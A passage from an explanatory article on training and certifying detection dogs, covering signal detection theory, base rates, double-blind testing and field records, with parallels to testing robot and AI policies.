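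They also spent an hour a day for ten days training the dogs to associate a tone with food. In experiments, such a tone makes rats press a lever more often after the lever has stopped producing food. But it did not improve the dogs' searching. The dogs timed out slightly more often when the tone was on, perhaps because they were looking at the speaker.

DeChant and colleagues suggest occasionally rewarding dogs for completing a blank search. In real searches, a handler who did this would sometimes reward a dog that had missed a target. The risk may be small, because the dogs in these experiments rarely sniffed the powder and moved on, but none of the experiments in the series tested this.

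### Making targets rarer during training

The third study took the opposite approach and made training more like work. Nine dogs continued to train with powder in 90% of trials. For the other nine, the researchers lowered that share by ten percentage points each time a dog scored at least 85% in two sessions, until the share reached 20%. A dog whose score dropped went back a level. This is shaping applied to persistence. Each correct alert still earned a treat, but more searches ended without one.

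All the dogs then spent five days in the work room, where 10% of trials had a target. Dogs from the gradual program were right on 91% of trials and found 98% of the targets, compared with 60% and 71% for the others. However, the averages for the gradual program leave out a dog called Pumpkin, who stopped working in both rooms. A trainer who uses this method has to watch for dogs that cannot tolerate it.

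The researchers repeated the experiment with 23 certified explosives dogs and their regular handlers, using six boxes. In a first test with 10% targets, the dogs were right about 67% of the time. Over three days, 12 dogs trained with fewer and fewer targets, and 11 trained with 90% targets throughout. In a final test with 10%, 5% and then no targets, the gradual group was right 92% of the time and the other group 82%. The gradual group gave false alerts on 8% of trials and the other group on 17%. Since both groups had improved, some of the gain probably came from getting used to the boxes.

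The certified dogs rarely timed out. Unlike the shelter dogs, they had handlers who could watch them search and who sent them back to skipped boxes more than 800 times. When a dog starts to search less thoroughly at work, its handler can make up for it in the same way, but only by noticing which places the dog has skipped.

Gradual training makes searching more resistant to extinction but does not prevent extinction entirely. A dog that never finds anything at a site will eventually stop searching there, so DeChant and colleagues recommend combining this training with planting harmless scents for the dog to find.

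### Separating ability from readiness

A dog that gives more false alerts may have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or it may have become more willing to report. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It starts with the hit rate H (the share of targets the dog reports) and the false alert rate F (the share of non-targets it reports).

The theory assumes that every sample gives the dog some amount of evidence, which varies from sniff to sniff but is stronger on average for targets. The dog reports a target whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for targets and for non-targets, in standard deviations:

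d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%, so a dog with 90% hits and 5% false alerts has a d′ of about 2.9. A common measure of response bias is:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A negative c means the dog is quick to report, and a positive c means it holds back. The four dogs below are imaginary.

| Dog | Hits | False alerts | d′ | c |
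|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 73% | 1% | 2.9 | 0.86 |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.18 |
| Eager | 98% | 20% | 2.9 | −0.61 |
| Less sensitive | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.22 |

The first three dogs are equally good at telling targets from non-targets and differ only in their threshold. The last dog finds as many targets as the moderate dog, but it gives four times as many false alerts because it is less able to tell the difference.

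These formulas assume that the dog sniffed the sample. In the Texas Tech work room, the dogs reported 98% of the targets they sniffed, but their overall hit rate was 47%, which on its own would suggest a serious loss of sensitivity. Trainers therefore need to record whether a dog searched properly as well as whether it was right.

### Target frequency changes the threshold

Edwards and colleagues tested four pet dogs at the University of Waikato in New Zealand to see how the prevalence of targets affected detection. With no handler in the room, the dogs checked 17 samples one after another, of which 1 (6%) to 15 (88%) were targets. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but their bias shifted toward reporting when targets were common and away from it when targets were rare. People also become less inclined to report a target when they search images for rare objects. The dogs' hit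 rates stayed high at every prevalence, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a small decline.

These dogs kept working with 6% targets, while most of the Texas Tech dogs gave up at 10%. One likely reason is that the Waikato researchers lowered the share of targets in steps, from 41% to 29%, 18% and 6%, and waited for steady performance each time. Another is that the dogs had no room with more targets to compare with. Performance can still drop when rewards become too rare. In an earlier study of rats that screened sputum for tuberculosis, the hit rate began to fall when only 2% of the samples could earn a reward.

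A trainer can also shift the threshold on purpose. In another experiment, Edwards and colleagues varied how long five dogs had to hold their noses in place to report a target. The dogs correctly rejected 67% of non-targets with a four-second hold, 95% with a 6.5-second hold, and 99% with a 9.5-second hold, but their hit rate fell from 96% at 6.5 seconds to 85% at 9.5. With a longer hold, a dog loses more time on each false alert. The 67% figure may exaggerate the effect, because the four-second hold was tested first and the dogs later did better with even shorter holds.

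### Dogs before and after breakfast

Hunger might also affect a dog's threshold, since a hungry dog has more to gain from a treat. Researchers from Waikato and Adelaide University tested this with six dogs. The dogs had to recognize a mixture of four odors and reject other mixtures, which shared more odors with the target as the dogs improved. On some days the dogs ate breakfast before their first session, and on others after their last. The rates below come from *The Breakfast Effect Revisited*, a Waikato thesis (Yee, 2026), and d′ and c are calculated from them.

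| Measure | After breakfast | Before breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 89% | 89% |
| Non-targets correctly rejected | 54% | 49% |
| False alerts | 46% | 51% |
| d′ | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| c | −0.56 | −0.63 |

The difference in correct rejections was statistically significant (p = 0.016). In Adelaide University's *Hungry scent detection dogs more likely to ‘cry wolf’* (2026), Tim Edwards, one of the researchers, attributes the result to a change in how likely dogs are to report a target, not in their ability to smell.

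The hungry dogs gave more false alerts, but six dogs were too few to show why. If they had only become more willing to report, they should have found more targets too, with a hit rate of about 91% given the same d′ as after breakfast and 51% false alerts. If they had only lost sensitivity and kept the same c, their hit rate would have been about 86%. The actual rate was 89%, with a margin of error that covers both. Yee tested sensitivity and bias directly, using similar measures based on odds, and found no significant change in either (p = 0.318 and p = 0.467).

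A loss of sensitivity is at least plausible. Yee describes a 2012 study in which dogs were better at remembering where a treat was hidden when tested 30 minutes after breakfast than when tested without breakfast. One explanation is that the meal supplied glucose to the brain.

The experiment also has weaknesses. Until week 19 of the 32-week program, the researcher knew which dogs had eaten. The statistical analysis did not account for the difficulty of the mixtures, although one dog, at its hardest level, did 28 sessions after breakfast and only 14 before it. The university warns against simply giving working dogs a large meal before every job. A dog that works for a ball may also not respond to hunger the same way.

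### Optimists and pessimists

Some dogs may have a lower threshold by temperament. In a 2025 *PLOS One* study, Sharyn Bistre Dabbah and colleagues gave the bowl test described earlier to dogs trained to detect disease. In this test, a dog that hurries to a bowl in an ambiguous position counts as optimistic. The more pessimistic dogs tended to be better at ignoring samples without the target odor.

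This is consistent with a difference in bias, because a dog that expects food in an ambiguous bowl may also expect it when a smell is ambiguous. But fewer false alerts could also mean better discrimination, and a correlation does not show that temperament caused either. If the difference is in bias, a cautious dog would suit a screening program that sends people for unpleasant tests after every alert, while an eager dog would suit a search in which a miss could be fatal.

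### Why most alerts can be wrong

When targets are rare, even a good dog will be wrong most of the times it alerts. Suppose a dog with 90% hits and 5% false alerts checks 100,000 bags, and one in every 1,000 contains a target. It finds 90 of the 100 targets. It also alerts at 5% of the other 99,900 bags, which is 4,995 false alerts. The share of its alerts that are correct is:

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

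In a training session where half the bags contained targets, 95% of the same dog's alerts would be correct. The dog is just as good at the airport, but it has far more chances to make a false alert there.

A more cautious dog helps only a little. The cautious dog in the earlier table, with 73% hits and 1% false alerts, would be right in 6.8% of its alerts and would miss 27 targets instead of 10. It works better to have a second dog check every bag that the original dog reported. If the second dog is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, both dogs will report 81 targets and about 250 bags without one, so 24% of their shared alerts will be correct. The gain is smaller if the same non-target smell, such as a sandwich, misleads both dogs.

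An alert is still useful evidence. In this example it raises the chance of a target from 0.1% to 1.8%, which may well justify opening the bag. *The utility and relative cost of using detection dogs* (Baker, 2026) similarly recommends treating a dog's alert in surveys of the Julia Creek dunnart, a threatened Australian marsupial, as only a "probable record" unless a second method confirms it. If the animal is rare enough, though, an alert may not even make its presence probable.

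### Does a policy stop searching?

A policy with fixed parameters does not undergo extinction during deployment, but if it has a memory, and especially if it takes its previous reward as an input, it could still search less after a long run without targets. Engineers should therefore include such runs in their tests.

A policy that keeps learning can stop searching, much as the dogs did. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each target it reports, finds 90% of the targets when it searches, and loses 0.02 per search for the energy it uses. If 10% of places contain a target, a search is worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.07 on average. If only one place in 1,000 does, a search is worth 0.0009 − 0.02 = −0.0191, and the robot earns more by standing still. The learning has worked correctly, but the designer has set the wrong reward. Planting targets would help, as it does with dogs. The designer could also reward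 each completed search, as long as the robot cannot get that reward without searching.

A neural network can also lose the skill itself, whereas the Texas Tech dogs still recognized the powder when they sniffed. The same adjustable numbers in the network serve many situations, so training on common situations can damage its response to a rare one. The NetHack policies described earlier lost their skills for later levels in this way while they practiced the opening levels.

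How much a network forgets depends on how it is trained. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal taught new tasks to language models and a robot-control model, either by reward or by having them imitate correct examples. The models trained by reward forgot less than models that reached the same skill on the new task by imitation, apparently because reward training changed their behavior less overall. The same year, Hongyao Tang and colleagues studied reward-trained policies that faced one task after another and gradually became worse at learning. The policies learned better when the researchers limited how much each update changed their outputs in unrelated situations.

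Engineers can also mix old examples into new training, the equivalent of a refresher session for a dog. The computer version takes much less effort, because the examples can be stored and replayed at any time.

### How training sets a policy's threshold

A fixed policy also keeps the threshold that it learned in training. Suppose a policy earns b for a hit, loses k for a false alert, and gets nothing for moving on. If p is the probability that a sample is a target, reporting it pays on average when:

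p > k / (b + k)

With b and k both equal to 1, the policy should report anything more likely than not to be a target. If the penalty for a false alert is 9 instead, it should report only when p is above 90%.

The value of p depends on how common targets are. Suppose a sensor reading is nine times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. If half the training samples are targets, p is 90%. If one sample in 1,000 is a target, the odds are 9 to 999, and p is only 0.9%. The Waikato dogs became more reluctant to report as targets became rarer. A fixed policy would keep reporting this reading at work as if half the samples were still targets. If the network outputs a probability, an engineer can correct it with the same arithmetic. If it outputs only an action, the engineer may have to retrain it with realistic target frequencies or a larger penalty for false alarms.

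The clearest recent evidence that scoring changes this threshold comes from language models. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that models make things up partly because most tests give "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same zero, so guessing can only help. The same month, Zhepei Wei and colleagues trained models with a reward that scored a wrong answer below an admission of not knowing. Those models gave far fewer wrong answers than models trained with a reward that scored the two equally. Although these systems use language, the effect depends only on the scores, so it should also apply to a robot choosing between reporting and moving on. The longer nose hold at Waikato probably worked for the same reason, because it made false alerts less worthwhile.

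## Testing a team before it is trusted

A dog can score well in training by watching its handler, remembering old samples or alerting to anything that smells new. Before an agency relies on the dog's alerts, someone has to test the dog in a way that makes these shortcuts fail. Testers judge the dog and handler together because the handler calls the alert in a real search.

### What a certification test contains

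American agencies use many different tests. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), known as Standard 092, is a national model for explosives dogs. To earn a certificate, a team must pass the first three searches in the table and at least one more, such as the odor recognition test.

| Search | Minimum size | Targets |
|---|---|---|
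| Baggage or parcels | 10 items | At least 2, with at least 5 items for each target |
| Rooms | 3 rooms | No more than 1 per room, and at least one room with none |
| Vehicles | 10 vehicles | No more than 1 for every 5 vehicles |
| Odor recognition | 18 containers | At least 6, plus at least 6 distractors |

The targets are real explosives from six families, including TNT, ammonium nitrate and black powder. For most searches, the tester hides at least a quarter of a pound (113 grams) half an hour or more in advance so the odor has time to spread. A blank is an item with no added smell, while a distractor has some other smell, such as food or tape. Testers can also use clean gloves and bags of the kind trainers use to handle explosives, because a dog that has learned the smell of the packaging will alert to those too.

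The handler does not know the number or location of the targets, but the assessor usually does. Standard 092 recommends, but does not require, that at least one part of the test be double-blind. The assessor must not be someone who routinely trains the team.

To pass, a team must find at least 90% of the targets and keep its false alert rate to 10% or less. The certificate lasts up to a year and covers one handler with one dog. Other tests have different pass marks. On WSCJTC's *Scoresheet for Narcotic Detection Dog Team Canine Performance Standards* (2024), which Washington State uses for drug dogs, a first false response counts for 10 points and a second means failure. O*NET OnLine's *Narcotic Detection K-9 Team Test* describes a test that allows no misses or false alerts.

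### None of 54 teams passed

Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tried out Standard 092 on 56 working teams from police forces, government agencies and private companies. They tested 20 teams in an office building in the Southwest, 17 at a university in the Southeast and 19 in a prison in the West. Each trial took two days. The teams did the standard searches and six more realistic ones, involving people carrying bags, the insides of vehicles, piles of boxes or luggage, and open ground.

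Two teams left after the first morning, and none of the other 54 met the standard. The best team came close, with 88% correct alerts and 6% false alerts. Only eight teams found 70% or more of the targets, and three of those gave too many false alerts. Another 21 teams found between 36% and 50%, and 15 found less than 35%.

Teams that did well on the standard tests generally did well in the realistic scenarios. The top eight averaged 79% on the standard tests and 86% in the scenarios, where four of them found every target. Exceptions included two teams that found no more than half the targets in the standard tests but 80% and 100% in the scenarios. The general match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the standard predicts success at an airport. The two kinds of test took place at the same sites on the same days and shared five types of explosive, so a hot day or an unfamiliar explosive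 could have lowered both scores.

### Sealed boxes and marker pens

This was the field test in which detection in taped boxes rose from 5% on the first day to 67% on the second. Those figures come from the first site and a single explosive, which one of 20 teams found on the first day and eight of 12 on the second. At the second site, where the researchers folded the boxes shut without tape, seven of ten teams found it on the first day and all ten on the second. Those boxes also had no packing material, so tape may not account for the whole difference between the sites. At the first site, fewer teams searched on the second day, so the improvement may partly reflect which teams they were.

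Results did not always improve with practice. At the third site, detection of another explosive fell from 92% on the first day to 35% on the second. Outside the odor recognition tests, the explosive was hidden in a room on the first day and in a parcel on the second. The parcel was a harder hiding place, which may explain much of the drop.

The dogs gave false alerts to distractors more often than to blanks (14% versus 8% in the scenarios). Marker pens and anti-static bags drew the most false alerts. Trainers label containers of explosives with markers and store explosives in anti-static bags, so both smells may often have been present when the dogs earned a reward.

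Among the blanks, an empty container for training samples drew the most false alerts. Familiarity could explain this too, but a handler interviewed by Sucher and colleagues gave the opposite explanation. She said her dog had never encountered the container before, and "to her that's something foreign." Some handlers thought their dogs had learned that anything unusual was likely to earn a reward. A tester could separate the two explanations by adding a new container unrelated to explosives, which should draw alerts from a dog that responds to novelty but not from one that responds to familiar training equipment.

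### Why the scores were so low

Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the test was harder than those the teams were used to, and that the dogs may have been tired, hot or unsettled. Four of the six explosives are also difficult or expensive to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, at certification. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, blames the lack of support for handlers. "I don't think the standards are too high," she says in FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*.

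The study's most serious limitation is that it was not double-blind. Two evaluators watched every search knowing where the targets were, and they told the handler at once whether an alert was correct. A trainer writing in Pest Management Professional describes how an evaluator can give away the answer, such as by standing in a doorway until the team finds the target or sighing with relief when the dog leaves an empty spot. Hints like these would probably have raised the scores, so a double-blind test might have produced even worse results. But an evaluator's behavior could also mislead a team into a false alert, and the study cannot show how often either happened.

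Sucher and colleagues interviewed handlers at the second and third sites and surveyed others across the country. Of the 62 handlers who completed the survey, most said certification was compulsory for them, but only 14% of those who answered the question had certified a dog under Standard 092. About a quarter used no formal training guide. The researchers recruited partly through social media, so these figures may not represent handlers in general.

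In the interviews, private contractors said they had little hope of getting some of the explosives. Others had too little time, including one who could "count on two hands" the times he had been able to run his dog. Standard 092 requires at least 16 hours of training a month, but handlers said that nobody consistently checks whether teams do it. Some wanted the test to include more breaks for the dogs, while others thought its searches were too short to test stamina. Several wanted a list of possible distractors, but trainers could then teach dogs to ignore the listed items without making them better at ignoring other smells.

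Many handlers still found the test useful because it exposed weaknesses that had not shown up in their ordinary training. One wanted more chances to make mistakes in testing and "not out there."

### When the evaluator doesn't know either

*Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing* (Quigley-McBride, Prada-Tiedemann and Helfers, 2026) gives the best evidence on how much the evaluator's knowledge matters. It analyzes annual certification tests of 133 drug detection teams from 2012 to 2017, including 667 first attempts and 132 second attempts. Fred Helfers is the retired handler mentioned earlier who rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs.

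| Search | Pass rate, single-blind | Pass rate, double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94% | 72% |
| Luggage | 100% | 88% |

The drop is what one would expect if teams had been picking up hints from evaluators, but it does not prove that they were. The two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways, and a handler who knows there may be nothing to find could also become less confident and misread the dog.

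Many teams that failed a double-blind trial passed on their second attempt. The researchers take this as a sign that a little practice may fix the problem, but luck could produce the same pattern. If every team had a 72% chance of passing any vehicle trial, then 72% of those that failed would pass a second one without learning anything, and about 92% of all teams would pass within two attempts (1 − 0.28²). An agency that allows retests should therefore look at the results of both attempts.

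Dogs can score very well in double-blind tests. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* (Rojas-Guevara, Prada-Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Colombian police certified four dogs to find trafficked wildlife by smells such as macaw feathers and boa skin. The dogs identified at least 95% of targets and rejected at least 95% of decoys. Two gave false alerts to pig hooves on the first day but did not repeat the mistake. The police had carefully selected these four from 22 dogs, so the result does not show how well an average dog would do.

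### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a dog gives no false alerts in *n* blank trials. If its true false alert rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

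| Blank trials with no false alert | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A dog that correctly ignores ten empty boxes could still give false alerts at a quarter of all empty boxes, so a strict pass mark cannot make up for a short test. Five false alerts in 100 trials put the upper bound on the false alert rate at about 10%, which is much better evidence than a perfect score in ten.

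The trials also have to be independent and resemble the work. If a dog ignores 100 identical new cardboard boxes, the tester has good evidence that it ignores new cardboard but still knows almost nothing about how it will respond to marker pens.

The same formula applies to missed targets. A dog that finds all six targets in an odor recognition test may still miss up to 39% of similar targets. Pass marks below 100% are just as uncertain when a test has few targets. For example, a team tested on 12 targets must find at least 11 to reach 90%.

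| Share of targets the team finds in the long run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 88% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 70% | 9% |

A third of teams with a true detection rate of 90% would fail this test, and more than a quarter of teams with a true rate of only 80% would pass. Bad luck can therefore explain why one good team fails, but it can't explain why all 54 teams failed.

### What field records can show

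A working dog may do more searches in a year than any certification test could include, so its field record seems to offer better evidence. In Australia, the New South Wales Ombudsman's 2006 review of two years of police work with drug dogs counted 10,211 alerts, and police found drugs in only 26% of the searches that followed. In 2011 the *Chicago Tribune* analyzed three years of official data on traffic stops by suburban police. Officers found drugs or drug equipment after 44% of alerts, but after only 27% of those involving Hispanic drivers. The gap is consistent with handlers' expectations affecting the alerts, but doesn't prove that they did.

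A dog may have alerted correctly even if the search finds no drugs. The drugs may be too well hidden for the officer to find, or there may be too little to see. The dog may also have smelled odor left by drugs that somebody removed from the car or used before getting in. In that case, the dog has done what its trainer taught it to do, but the driver has still been through a search for drugs that were not there. The AAFS Standards Board's draft *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025) states that nobody can distinguish a leftover odor from a false alert in the field, and that a dog's alert alone is not enough to charge someone with a crime.

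The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). In 2006, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found no drugs that Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

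Florida's supreme court had ruled that prosecutors must produce a dog's field records, including alerts that led to nothing, to prove the dog reliable. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records can hide a dog's misses, because officers usually do not search a car when the dog stays quiet. The records can also exaggerate its false alerts, because the dog may have smelled drugs that officers failed to find or odor left by drugs that were gone. In a controlled test, the tester knows where the drugs are. A court may therefore presume that an alert justifies a search if a genuine organization has certified the dog, or if the dog has recently completed a training program that tested it. The defendant can still challenge the quality of the test or the handler's behavior.

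Kagan was right that a controlled test can measure things a field record cannot, but her argument depends on the test being good. The double-blind results suggest that a pass can be misleading when the evaluator knows the answer. The ACLU argues in a brief that certification should not be enough without evidence that the particular dog is reliable. Even before the ruling, Ensminger and Papet found that courts generally rejected claims of cueing when a dog had good records or a certificate.

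Counting only the successes would also be a mistake. The AAFS Standards Board allows confirmed finds as evidence of an explosives team's ability but excludes alerts that nobody could confirm. Under this rule, a dog that alerted at every car would eventually accumulate an impressive list of finds. It would be fairer to record every search, including those with no alert. Testers could also mix in cars that have never contained drugs, without telling the handler, so that leftover drug odor could not explain an alert at one of them.

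### Rats in a minefield

Mine clearance gives much better field records, because people can check the ground again. The 20 rats that APOPO announced in December 2025 had to pass an external test before they could work in Cambodia. In 2011, Alan Poling and colleagues reported that earlier rats had searched 93,400 square meters in Mozambique and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People with metal detectors then found no mines that the rats had missed.

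The rats gave an average of 0.33 false alarms per 100 square meters, fewer than international standards allow for accreditation. Over the whole area, that would be about 300 false alarms, or roughly three for every explosive device. The share of correct alerts was about as low as for the Australian drug dogs. But the rats had narrowed 93,400 square meters to a few hundred spots, and the second search showed that they had not missed any mines. By contrast, nobody knows how many of the people a drug dog passes without an alert are carrying drugs.

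### Testing a policy

A policy with fixed parameters is much easier to test than a dog. It does not get tired or learn from the test, and an engineer can run thousands of copies at once. If a walking policy completes a million independent simulated runs without falling, the 3/n rule puts its fall rate below about 3 in a million. The result also applies to every exact copy on the same kind of robot, while a handler with two dogs has to certify with each one.

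That bound applies only to the mix of situations in the simulator. Suppose 1% of the situations the robot will meet, such as wet leaves on a slope, are missing from the simulator. The policy might fail in all of them, so its real failure rate could still be about 1%. A billion more simulated runs would not reduce this figure. About 300 real runs without a failure, in places drawn at random from where the robot will work, would establish the same 1% bound without the simulator.

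Engineers can also use a few real runs to correct the results of many simulated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The engineer recreates 50 of those set-ups with a real robot, which succeeds in 40 of them, while the simulated robot succeeded in 45. The simulator overestimated the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80%. In 2025 Apurva Badithela and colleagues tested robot arms using a statistical method based on this idea, which reduced the number of real runs they needed by 20–25%. The saving is modest because a correction based on only a few real runs is itself uncertain.

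People can bias a robot's test even if the robot never sees them. They may put the object in an easier position for the policy they hope will win, or count a clumsy grasp as a success. In 2025, Pranav Atreya and colleagues set up a network of testers at seven universities, who compared pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which was which. The testers chose their own tasks and surroundings, so the policies faced more varied conditions than one laboratory could offer. The same year, the Toyota Research Institute reported testing its robot policies in 1,800 real runs, which were blind and in random order, and more than 47,000 simulated runs. Many of these policies follow written instructions, but blind testing would work equally well for those that do not.

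Even in a perfect simulator, tests can miss a serious weakness if they never reach the situations that expose it. The rules of Go are easy to simulate exactly, and the program KataGo had become far stronger than any human by playing millions of games against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it. Their best version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, mainly by luring it into building a large circular group of stones that it failed to protect. A human player learned the strategy and won without a computer's help. Such positions were evidently too rare in ordinary games for normal testing to expose the problem.

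A tester who wants to find rare failures should look for them deliberately. In 2018 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did this for simulated driving and walking. They used weaker versions of a policy, which failed more often, to learn which situations were dangerous, and then tested the finished policy in those situations. This revealed failures in minutes or hours that random testing would have taken days to find. The tester then has to adjust the measured failure rate for having chosen hard cases. If a robot falls in 10% of its tests on ice but only 1% of its real walks are on ice, falls on ice add 0.1 percentage points to its overall failure rate.

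A developer can also spoil a good test by using it too often. Standard 092 recommends that the target samples in a certification test not come from the team's own training. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same scenarios is effectively training on the test, even though the policy is not updated during the test. The final test needs scenarios that nobody has used during development.
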